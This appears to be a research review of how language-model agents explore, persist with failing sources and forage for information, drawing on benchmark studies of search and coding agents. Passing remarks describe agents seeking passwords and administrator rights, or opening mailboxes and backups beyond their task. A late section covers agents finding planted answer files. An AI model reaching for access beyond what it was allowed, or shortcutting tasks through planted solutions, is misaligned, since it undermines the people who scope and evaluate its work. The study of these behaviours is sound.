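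In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured errors by looking for moves that no sensible strategy would include. Their agents moved around a grid to find and complete hidden tasks, some of which had to be completed before others. An agent could see what a square contained only by stepping on it. If no known task was ready to complete, the agent needed to explore, and if the final task was ready, it needed to go to it. In most other situations, either exploring or completing a known task was reasonable.

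A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square. That test alone would miss an agent pacing between two targets, since each step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also keep a count of wasted movement since the agent last made progress,

S = c + e + n.

Here c is the number of loops the agent has closed, e counts crossings of the same link beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same square beyond the second. If there are several targets, a step that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. For example, if an agent steps from square X to Y, back to X and then to Y again, it crosses the same link a third time, so its last step is an error.

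Across 13 models, exploration error on a logarithmic scale accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in success, and exploitation error for less than 1 percent. This is partly due to the test's design, because an agent can't finish without finding the hidden tasks. Exploration error also counts wasted steps, so it doesn't show how widely an agent explored. Equally successful agents can differ in breadth. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every map, but in the second half of their runs Gemini stepped onto more new squares, while Claude tended to head straight for known targets.

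Much of what looked like poor exploration came from GPT-4.1 losing track of where it had already been. When Park and colleagues gave it a structured record of the map and the known tasks, its success rate rose from 63 to 93 percent and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053.

In the open-ended game Little Alchemy 2, players also have to judge which discoveries will lead to others. They combine elements, such as water and fire, to make new ones, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible pairs work. In the first version of *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) found that people discovered 42 elements on average in 500 tries. GPT-4o discovered 35, and two Llama 3.1 models discovered 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177, so not every model explored less well than people.

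Pan and colleagues distinguished between uncertainty, a preference for rarely used elements, and empowerment, a preference for elements that open up many further combinations. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements in the game, while "alien" leads to only one. People used both preferences, while most models gave almost no weight to empowerment. Only o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature led the other models to try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing.

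The title's explanation, that models think too fast, comes from examining the layers through which Llama 3.1 70B processes text. The signal most closely related to uncertainty appeared in layer 2, the one for the model's choice in layer 1, and the one for empowerment in layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model largely decides before it takes empowerment into account. Switching off the empowerment signal reduced the model's use of empowerment, as they expected. But switching off the uncertainty signal made most moves invalid, which suggests that this signal has other functions too.

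Later layers can still change the output, so an early signal doesn't prove an early decision. The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from one older model. In the published version, Pan and colleagues add that DeepSeek's reasoning model repeatedly went back over combinations and past trials before choosing, which fits the idea that longer reasoning helps.

### Is varied sampling curiosity?

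Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents explore "stochastically", by varying their actions, and that researchers should not call this curiosity. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while an agent runs. Raising the temperature or generating many candidate answers draws more varied actions from the same model without improving its picture of the environment. Drawing on older research into artificial curiosity, they would reserve the word for systems that meet four criteria:

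- The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Observations during the task improve those predictions.
- The system chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- The improvement lasts after the observations have left the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

A fifth criterion, that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work. In one example, an agent generates many hypotheses about a new material and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would instead predict the outcome of each experiment under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses.

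The best reply is that models do learn during a task. A model's predictions become more accurate as observations accumulate in its context, which some researchers describe as an implicit form of Bayesian updating. On this view, fixed weights hardly matter. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning could meet the first two criteria, but they argue that the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task rather than to learn, and that the learning is lost when the text that produced it leaves the context. They also cite research in which agents discovered useful information but failed to act on it.

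Amayuelas and colleagues' answer seems too sweeping on the third criterion. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models preferred uncertain arms in the two-armed game, which is at least the behaviour the criterion describes. On the fourth, an agent can save notes to a file, and Amayuelas and colleagues allow that a system with a memory could qualify. They also say that when nobody can inspect how a system chooses, we should conclude only that its curiosity has not been demonstrated. This is easier to defend than their claim that current agents are not curious. They propose a useful test of whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions with similar value to the task.

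We could settle the dispute and still not know how many files an agent will open. A curious agent might run one well-chosen query where an agent exploring at random would run twenty. But it might also search widely, as Kilpatrick and El Hady's information-seeking forager did when patches refilled.

### From buttons to a file system

Developers have since released successors to all the commercial models in these experiments, including GPT-5. Newer models may explore better, since reasoning helped in most of the comparisons, and developers can also train models on bandits directly. The structure of the tests is a more lasting reason that the results are hard to apply to an agent with a shell (a program for running typed commands) and hundreds of files.

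Bandits have few arms, and UCB tries each of them once before it applies its formula. If each of 5,000 files were an arm, UCB would not finish this first pass in 50 steps, and in 5,000 steps it would open every file on the drive, including the private ones. Good exploration with five buttons would therefore be extremely broad in a file system, so a model that explores too little in a bandit test doesn't necessarily open too few files. An arm also keeps giving rewards after it has been tried, unlike a file that the agent has already read.

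Labels matter more when an agent can't try everything. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied the names of three arms without changing their payouts. They scaled regret so that always choosing the worst arm scores 1. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16, close to UCB's 0.15. Its regret was 0.00 when the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the payouts, and swapping "Highest" and "Lowest" raised its regret to 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resisted most misleading names but had a regret of 0.56 in a clothing task that required more background knowledge.

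These figures come from only ten runs per condition, but the effect on Qwen is too large to dismiss. File names are usually informative, so an agent that follows them will often search narrowly and well. But it may also go straight to a folder called "final contracts" and never find the signed copy in "misc". Austin and colleagues also found that models switched arms more when all payouts were negative, even though the gaps between arms were the same. A run of failed commands might have a similar effect on an agent, but the researchers didn't test agents with tools.

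The bandit arms are also harmless, and regret, like the standard foraging models, has no term for damage to anyone else. This omission matters most for empowerment, which Pan and colleagues found lacking in most models. A good explorer in the alchemy game looks for elements that make many further discoveries possible. Passwords and administrator rights similarly make many further actions possible in a company's file system, so the skill that makes a better player could also make an agent more likely to seek access it should not have.

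## When do agents leave a source that has stopped helping?

The sources an agent uses can stop being useful altogether, unlike a bandit's arms. When a search index goes out of date, for example, the agent still receives text, but the text no longer helps. Leaving at the first bad result would be hasty, because a reworded query might work or the source might recover. But an agent should usually become more willing to leave as the run of bad results gets longer.

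Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, built an environment to test whether agents leave a source that has stopped helping. Their agents answered questions by combining facts from two paragraphs in a library of ten. Each agent had eight actions, which it could use to search the library, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish by giving an answer. To make the library fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. They ran each question in six versions. The library worked throughout in one and failed throughout in another. In three more it recovered after one, two or three bad results, and in the last it failed after two good results. Neither giving up at once nor persisting to the end was right in every version.

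After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent whether that result was useful or useless. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it could not affect the run.

It is harder to measure whether agents act on these judgements. If a library fails from the start, the run of bad results grows with every step, so an agent that simply stops late will seem to be responding to the evidence. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever it had read, scored +0.50 on a measure that compared stopping after long and short runs of failures. The main measure therefore compares different histories at the same step:

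Δ = p_a − p_b.

Here p_a is the share of agents that answer after judging every result so far useless, and p_b is the share that answer after judging the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Suppose that after five results, agents answer in 30 of 100 histories of the first kind and 5 of 50 of the second. The difference, p_a − p_b, is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, so stopping was more likely after an unbroken run of failures. Zhang and colleagues average this difference over decisions after three to six results to get a score. An agent that stops at a fixed time or at a deadline scores zero. A negative score means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which can be sensible.

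### Accurate judgements that agents rarely act on

Zhang and colleagues recorded six agents' judgements of search results, and all six called a failing library's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Four of them weren't calling everything useless, because they also recognised a paragraph containing a needed fact 77 to 98 percent of the time when they first saw it. Qwen2.5-7B did so 57 percent of the time. Search-R1, a model trained to search with reinforcement learning (a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely), also called 89 percent of genuine results useless.

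Five of the seven agents in the study answered on at most 7 percent of questions after five useless results in a row. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284, so it often had the answer in memory. The result held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, where the three smaller models answered on at most 3 percent of items after five useless results.

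The agents' actions didn't follow their own estimates of whether further searching would help, so those estimates don't seem to explain why they continued. The researchers asked copies of three models for the chance of success if they continued and the chance if they answered immediately. The models erred in different directions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

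Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the library failed throughout. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the library had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result. But of the 65 questions where, in a parallel run, it had judged five results in a row useless, it used up its actions on 29. The researchers used stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1, only to label transcripts. Agents built on those models may stop more sensibly.

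The test also gave agents no way to report that they had found nothing. Agents that left the library had to guess from memory, and a developer might well prefer an agent that keeps looking to one that guesses. Agents given only the basic prompt weren't told that an unanswered question counted as wrong, or that their actions would run out. Continuing to search was defensible for them, so the versions with fuller instructions are better evidence of a fault in the agents.

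### What fuller instructions changed

Zhang and colleagues added information to the prompt in several ways. The table gives Δ for the four open models they tested most fully.

| What the agent was given | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, and the number of actions left | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
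| Permission, and a stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Actions left, and a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| A stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission barely changed the overall success of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier whether or not the library would recover. The model's success rose from 1 to 20 percent on a permanently failed library, but fell from 50 to 37 percent on a library that recovered after three bad results. With the recovering library, it answered 55 percent of questions before seeing any genuine result.

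A stated action budget, a counter and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong made the three smaller models wait until the deadline to answer. On a failed library, they gave 51 to 79 percent of their answers on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. These models made about twice as many searches but got no more questions right. Qwen3-32B was less likely to wait for the deadline, but it still made 46 percent more searches without getting more questions right.

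The written stopping rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama and Qwen3-32B partly followed it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B responded to it by answering early, regardless of what they had found. Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never stopped without the rule, answered on 56.5 percent of questions with a failed library when given the rule, but whether it stopped depended only weakly on the evidence.

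Each search carried a penalty of 0.05 points, and a correct answer earned 1 point. The three smaller models still didn't stop until the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question and averaged 66 percent success over the six versions, compared with 52 percent on the basic prompt and 61 percent under the enforced rule. Part of this lead may come from how the later runs handled badly formatted replies. Haiku's decisions to stop also didn't depend on the evidence, so the penalty improved its results without making it better at recognising when a source had stopped helping. A developer who cares only about success on similar questions might reasonably choose the penalty, but its benefit depends on the agent already knowing many of the answers.

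Δ stayed negative for all three models tested, even when the researchers wrote the running count into the conversation at every step and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. They did this to test whether the agents had judged each result correctly but lost count.

Longer reasoning did not fix the problem either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B gave an answer on 97 percent of questions when the library had failed, up from 11 percent. But when the library recovered after two failures, it answered before receiving any genuine result on 47 percent of questions. Search-R1's training also had mixed results. When the library had failed, the model answered after one or two searches on 27 percent of questions and searched to the end on 45 percent.

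### A second source and an enforced exit

In another version, agents had a backup search tool that used an intact copy of the library. The prompt described it as slower and costlier than the main tool, and suggested using it when the main tool's results weren't useful. This is closer to leaving one patch for another, and agents can leave without guessing an answer. Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95 percent of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73 percent, typically at the first useless result. Both models had almost never abandoned the failed library when the only way to leave was to answer, so their persistence there seems to have been at least partly due to having no better source to use.

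That explanation doesn't work for Llama, which had switched on only 17 percent of questions by the fourth action. It got 5 percent of questions right with the main tool broken, against 50 percent with it working, although a good source was one call away. Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49 percent. No model without help became appreciably more likely to leave as useless results accumulated. (The measure says little about Qwen3-32B here, because it had usually left before a long run could form.)

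In the enforced version, the harness removed every action except answering once the agent had made five "useless" judgements in a row. This design guarantees a positive Δ, so success and cost are more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5's success on a failed library rose from 0 to 38 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 40 to 51 percent. Across all six versions, success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for Haiku and the open models in the table. Doubling the budget did not change the stopping point under the rule.

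Some of this gain came from stopping more often. When Zhang and colleagues gave the rule random judgements, with "useless" appearing as often as it did in the model's own, Qwen2.5-7B kept about three-quarters of its improvement. Qwen3-8B kept only about a fifth, so the timing of stops mattered much more for Qwen3-8B. The judgements also don't have to come from the agent, since a crude check of how many of the question's words appeared in a result worked about as well.

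An enforced limit can make an agent give up too soon. When the library recovered after five failures, the limit cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41 to 20 percent. The right limit therefore depends on how the source tends to fail. The failures in the main test were also unusually obvious. When the results were instead paragraphs that were on topic but unhelpful, the open models' judgements were less accurate, though still 84 to 98 percent correct, and the agents answered after five useless results on 2 to 23 percent of questions.

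The rule keeps a run narrow because it leaves the agent no other source to open. In a company's file system, an agent that lost one search tool could still open mailboxes and backups, and it might do so if it tends to search more widely after a failure. A harness that makes an agent leave a source should also control which sources the agent can open next.

### Is this the same as overharvesting?

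Most of the agents in this experiment showed no threshold for leaving a library that had stopped helping. Each further useless result lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised it. An agent that searches such a library until its budget runs out may resemble an animal that stays in a patch too long, which ecologists call overharvesting. However, an overharvesting animal usually still responds to its surroundings but sets its threshold for leaving too low.

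A very patient agent could look the same in a short test. If it needed seven useless results before giving up, an eight-action budget would end the run before the difference showed, and Δ would be zero. The runs with 16 actions make this unlikely for two of the models. With the basic prompt and a failed library, Llama answered only 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B only 13, even with the extra actions. Qwen2.5-7B often stopped too early instead. It answered about half the questions, typically at its second action, after one bad result.

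The theorem also assumes that a patch runs down gradually, whereas this library could fail and recover all at once. A better comparison is the forager that Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady describe, which has to work out what kind of patch it is in. Suppose such a forager knew that the six versions were equally common and could recognise every failure. After one bad result, four versions would remain possible, and in one of them the next result would be good. The chance that the next result is good would be

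- 1/4 after one bad result,
- 1/3 after two,
- 1/2 after three, and
- 0 after four.

This forager should become more willing to stay after each of the first three failures, then leave after the fourth. The agents didn't know the odds, so they couldn't be expected to leave at exactly that point. But the calculation shows why, in this environment, staying after six failures is a mistake while staying after two or three isn't.

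For the smaller models, answering after five useless results in a row succeeded 15 to 17 percent of the time, while continuing to search succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. That comparison doesn't account for the extra searches, so the true advantage of answering was larger.

### Searching past the point of use

Agents can also search too long when the source works well. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search when more searching barely improves correctness but still uses more resources. They tested models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" For those questions, a correct response declined to answer or pointed out the problem.

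When Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini, since replaced, between 0 and 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven. On unanswerable questions, it did steadily worse as the number of searches allowed increased. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. An unanswerable question is like an environment in which every patch is empty. Moving to another source doesn't help, so the agent needs a rule for ending the search altogether.

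To compare costs, Xie and colleagues divided the total computation by the number of correct responses, with

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches.

Asking o4-mini to reason harder raised its token use from 517 to 1,492 per correct response, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4 to 60.0 percent. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, over 220 times as many as a basic model without search. These figures are averages over many questions, so they show that the models searched too much overall, but not at which step any particular run should have stopped.

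Developers can build a cost into the stopping decision. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, apply the idea to the tools an agent receives before it starts. Another component first ranks the tools by relevance, and a small learned model then decides how far down the list to go. If the first t tools have an expected value of V_t for the task, and the next tool costs c, one more tool is worth adding when

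(V_{t+1} − V_t) / c ≥ λ,

where λ is a price that the designer sets. This resembles the marginal value theorem, since both compare the next gain with a threshold, but a fixed λ doesn't rise in a richer environment as the theorem's threshold does.

When each tool adds value independently of the others, the rule is closer to the prey choice model. The best set contains every tool whose value per unit of cost is at least λ. Suppose λ is 0.2, and one tool adds 0.6 at a cost of 5 while another adds 0.3 at a cost of 1. Their ratios are 0.12 and 0.30, so the agent should get only the second. Ranking the tools by relevance alone would put the first one on top.

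Often, though, a task needs several tools together. If two tools each carry a penalty of 0.12 and the task is worth 1 only with both, adding one gives −0.12 and adding both gives 0.76. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stop without adding either. Feng and colleagues therefore train their model to compare stopping now with the best result available further down the list. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, this method cut the number of information-reading tools available to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with a similar success rate. They count privacy exposure among the drawbacks of extra tools, so the formula could in principle assign a larger penalty to a tool that reads personal records. However, the method fixes the number of tools before any of them runs, so it can't react if one turns out to be broken.

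Other designs act during the search. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that inserts the words "Stop searching" after several consecutive searches have added little. The method can also make the model continue if the model tries to stop while its searches are still productive and it is unsure of the answer. This is similar to the enforced rule of Zhang and colleagues, but the intervention happens in training, and the model later makes most of the decisions itself.

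The web collector in *PatchScout* follows Charnov's rule more closely. It leaves a group of linked pages when their recent or predicted yield falls below the average of the groups it has already searched. That average leaves out the time spent finding a new group, which the full theorem includes. Including it would keep the collector in each group somewhat longer. The designers chose the rule, so the collector's behaviour is not evidence that language models forage this way on their own.

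### Artificial foragers that learned when to leave

The most direct tests of the theorem in artificial agents come from much simpler systems that learned to forage from scratch. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) trained 12 neural network agents in a simulated field with two patches, varying the distance between them. A patch's reward shrank by about 1 percent with each step inside it, and entering one patch refilled the other. The agents had no built-in rule for when to leave a patch.

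The agents learned to stay longer when the patches were further apart, by about 9.6 steps for each extra metre, as the theorem predicts. They left after 122 steps on average, about 16 steps too late by the theorem's standard. Wispinski and colleagues traced this to discounting, a common feature of reinforcement learning that makes later rewards count for less. If each step of delay took 1 percent off a reward's value, a reward at the end of the average 58-step journey would count for 56 percent as much. The agent would then overvalue a small reward in the current patch. When the researchers included each agent's discounting in the calculation, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero.

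Discounting may also explain some overharvesting in animals, because it makes an agent stay for small immediate rewards. It can't explain why a language model keeps searching a library that no longer provides any.

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in a flat grid world. They compared DreamerV2, which learns a model of its world and plans with it, with PPO and R2D2, which learn only by trial and error. DreamerV2 stayed in patches for close to the recommended time at all four distances between them, usually slightly too long. PPO stayed much too long, and longest on the map where it should have left soonest. R2D2 never learned the task.

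Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict, rather than reward-seeking alone, drives good decisions about leaving. Their comparison supports a weaker claim, because they didn't tune any of the agents for the task and trained them for only 1.5 million steps. The agents in the 2022 study had no world model, yet after 120 million steps they came close to the optimum for the discounted task they faced. A world model may help agents learn when to leave much faster without being necessary for it.

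In both experiments, agents practised leaving patches repeatedly, and a patch's colour showed them how much reward remained. Language model agents seldom have either advantage. A search tool gives no signal that it has stopped working, and training mostly on tools that work does little to teach a model when to abandon one. The simple foragers' success suggests that training on failing sources could help, but Search-R1's results suggest that ordinary search training is not enough.

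### Foraging in a model's own memory

People who list animals tend to name a few from one group, such as farm animals, and then switch to another. Psychologists have modelled this as foraging in memory, with each group as a patch. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) looked for a similar process inside five small open models. For four of the models, they used activity in the middle layers to estimate which words the model was close to producing. They then counted how many of the 25 most active words belonged to the current group and hadn't yet appeared in the list.

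As this supply ran down, the models became more likely to switch groups. In three of the four models, the remaining supply predicted switching better than the number of animals left in the whole group. Leckie and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activity associated with switching in general. Strengthening it in Gemma 2 9B raised the share of items that began a new group from 29 to 70 percent, and reversing it cut the share to 7 percent. So the direction influences switching as well as predicting it, although changing it worked less reliably in some of the other models.

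Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were also tested in the experiment with the failing library. They can move on from a depleted group of animals, yet they fail to respond to a lengthening run of useless search results. One possible reason is that running out of animals directly changes which words the model is likely to write next, whereas another search request is as easy to write after six failures as after one. Nobody has tested this explanation. Using the switching signal to control a real search would also be premature, because Leckie and colleagues leave open whether it exists in tasks such as browsing the web or navigating code.

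The animal lists also test only part of the theorem, because the quality of the alternatives and the time needed to reach them were not varied. Models may also differ from people in how far they range. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared animal lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Consecutive animals were closer in meaning in the models' lists than in people's, and the models' lists covered a narrower range. No temperature setting made the models match people on every measure. Naming animals carries no penalty for a model and gives it no task to finish, so a narrow list doesn't imply that the same model will open few files.

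No published study appears to have fitted a patch-leaving model to a language model that uses tools. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language model agents in a grid world where they gathered energy to stay alive. The agents made more long moves than a random walker would, and they collected two to three times as much energy when they received the map as coordinates instead of a drawing made of text characters. The study measured foraging by energy and distance, but not by how long an agent stayed at a source before leaving.

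A direct test would give an agent several document collections whose useful results run out at known rates, and vary how many calls it takes to open a new collection. An agent that followed the marginal value theorem would stay longer when opening a new collection took more calls, and would leave rich and poor collections when their yield had fallen to the same rate. An overharvesting agent would show both patterns but stay somewhat too long in each collection, while an agent that left after a fixed time would show neither pattern.

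## How widely do agents range in software environments, and does it help them?

The best evidence on how widely agents range comes from coding agents, because developers have published thousands of their trajectories. Many come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

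Li and colleagues, who rearranged code to spread relevant information across more files, also counted files separately for each model. All eight models ran in the same simple harness, with a shell as their only tool.

| Model | Files opened | Bugs fixed | Files opened, rearranged code | Bugs fixed, rearranged code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | 38% | 7.1 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | 75% | 6.8 | 63% |
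| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.2 | 78% | 6.9 | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2.5 | 68% | 11.9 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 65% | 7.0 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.7 | 70% | 14.3 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 4.7 | 69% | 26.9 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3 | 71% | 24.9 | 54% |

On the original code, most models opened only two to five files per bug. GPT-5 opened a single file for 53.8 percent of the bugs it fixed, and at most three for 88 percent. Models that opened more files did not consistently fix more bugs. MiniMax-M2.7 fixed the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro opened nearly eight times as many files and fixed fewer. The counts are low partly because more than 80 percent of these bugs need a change to only one file, and the bug report often makes that file easy to find.

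The number of tools an agent has depends mostly on its harness. Terminus, a common harness, provides only a shell, SWE-agent provides three tools by default, and OpenHands provides over fifty. But a shell can run hundreds of programs, so an agent with one tool isn't necessarily limited in what it can reach.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten older agents on the same kind of bug. Claude 3.5 touched the most files, averaging 2.41 per task, while the others averaged 1.66 to 1.90. It fixed 24 percent of its bugs, while Claude 4 fixed 59 percent in the same harness. Oderinwale concludes that each model usually has a tipping point, past which touching more files is a sign that the agent is struggling rather than succeeding. But the paper gives no number for this point, and the graph supporting the conclusion counts files changed, not files read. It also doesn't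 separate easy bugs from hard ones, and a bug that requires changes to many files is likely to be harder.

### Why failed runs look longer

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows how much a bug's difficulty can distort such comparisons. The study analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted all 500 bugs. It measured steps rather than files, but difficulty affects both measures. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But among agents attempting the same bug, those that succeeded took more steps, an average of 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed.

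An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt ten easy bugs and ten hard ones. Suppose also that the number of steps depends only on the agent and the bug's difficulty, and that taking more steps doesn't affect success.

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 30 steps, fixes 9 of 10 | 20 steps, fixes 6 of 10 |
| Hard bugs | 60 steps, fixes 5 of 10 | 40 steps, fixes 1 of 10 |

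The careful agent's failed runs average 55 steps and its successful ones 41, because most of its failures are on hard bugs. The hasty agent's failed runs average 34 steps and its successful ones 23. Long runs therefore seem to be a bad sign within each agent's runs, but a good sign when both agents' runs are grouped by bug difficulty. Successful runs average 26 steps on easy bugs and 57 on hard ones, while failed runs average 22 and 47. The successful runs are longer in this grouping because the careful agent takes more steps and also produces most of the successes.

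Both impressions are wrong, because length made no difference in this example. To measure the effect of length, researchers would need many runs of one agent on one bug, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each bug. Differences in bug difficulty may also explain Oderinwale's tipping point, and are consistent with Li and colleagues' counts. GPT-5 opened an average of 2.15 files for the bugs it fixed and 2.83 over all bugs, which implies about 4.1 for those it failed to fix. An agent that opens more files on harder bugs will produce this pattern even if the extra reading helps.

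The order of an agent's actions predicted success better than the length of its runs did. Agents that made their first edit later fixed more bugs (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing fixed fewer (−0.78). Better models may both read first and fix more, so this doesn't prove that reading first causes success. Agents also barely adjusted when they started editing to suit the bug. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately whether the fix was simple or complex, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands consistently waited until about the tenth step.

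Some failures had little to do with how much an agent read. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that no agent fixed, though each needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in 10 of the 12 cases. In one case, a plotting program doubled a figure's resolution each time it saved and reloaded it. The agent understood the doubling but changed four files that handle the display, when the fix was three lines in the code for saving.

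### Reading more without understanding more

When Li and colleagues rearranged the code, agents opened more files but became less likely to move from reading to editing, a pattern they call exploration drift. The researchers think the agents fail to organise what they read into a usable picture of the code. To test this, they gave agents a summary of the rearranged structure. On tasks that required restoring a missing link between files, GPT-5's success rate rose from 11 to 82 percent.

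That summary explained how the researchers had altered the code, which spared the agent much of the work. In a fairer test, agents explored first, wrote their own summary and then used it to solve the task. This improved the performance of all four models on every type of task, without anyone telling the agents where to look.

Models that read about the same number of files can learn very different amounts. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026), a small preliminary study, let six models explore three artificial programs of 27 to 30 files, with 20 actions per program, and then report which files depended on which. The models opened between 11 and 15 files on average, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect map of the dependencies. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.15 after opening 12 files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66 after opening 13. The scoring exaggerates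 the gap somewhat, because a model got no credit for a correct dependency written in the wrong format. One model produced a better map by exploring than when it received every file at once.

### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete answers in the environment to measure separately whether agents found them and whether they used them. They used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench, which sets varied tasks in a command-line terminal; and AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars through simulated apps. On the first two, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, they added a command whose help text said it "returns the complete solution to this task".

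The researchers counted an answer as found once the file or command appeared in the text returned to the agent, and as used if any of the agent's later commands referred to it, even just to read it. The table covers gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained on terminal tasks. The last column shows how planting the answer affected gpt-oss-120b's success.

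| Benchmark | Runs that found the answer | Runs that used it | Success without and with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

The agents could use the answers. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file on Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95 percent of runs. Without that instruction, it used the answer in 37 percent of runs. However, it used the answer at least once in ten attempts on 82.5 percent of tasks, so its behavior varied considerably between runs of the same task.

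The benefit of a wider search depends on this second step. The share of runs that use an answer is

share that find it × share of those that then use it.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b found the answer 81 percent of the time and used 46 percent of the answers it found, so it both found and used the answer 37 percent of the time. Searching widely enough to find every answer would raise this only to 46 percent, while using every answer it already found would raise it to 81 percent. On AppWorld, it found the answer 97.5 percent of the time and used it 0.5 percent of the time, so a wider search would achieve almost nothing. Standard foraging models leave out this problem because in them an animal eats any food it finds and judges worth taking.

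### What changes how often agents use a find

More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b use answers on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised its use of answers from 11 to 37 percent. It found more answers and used a larger share of those it found, 46 percent instead of 18. On SWE-bench Verified, its use rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent, while on AppWorld it stayed near zero at every effort level.

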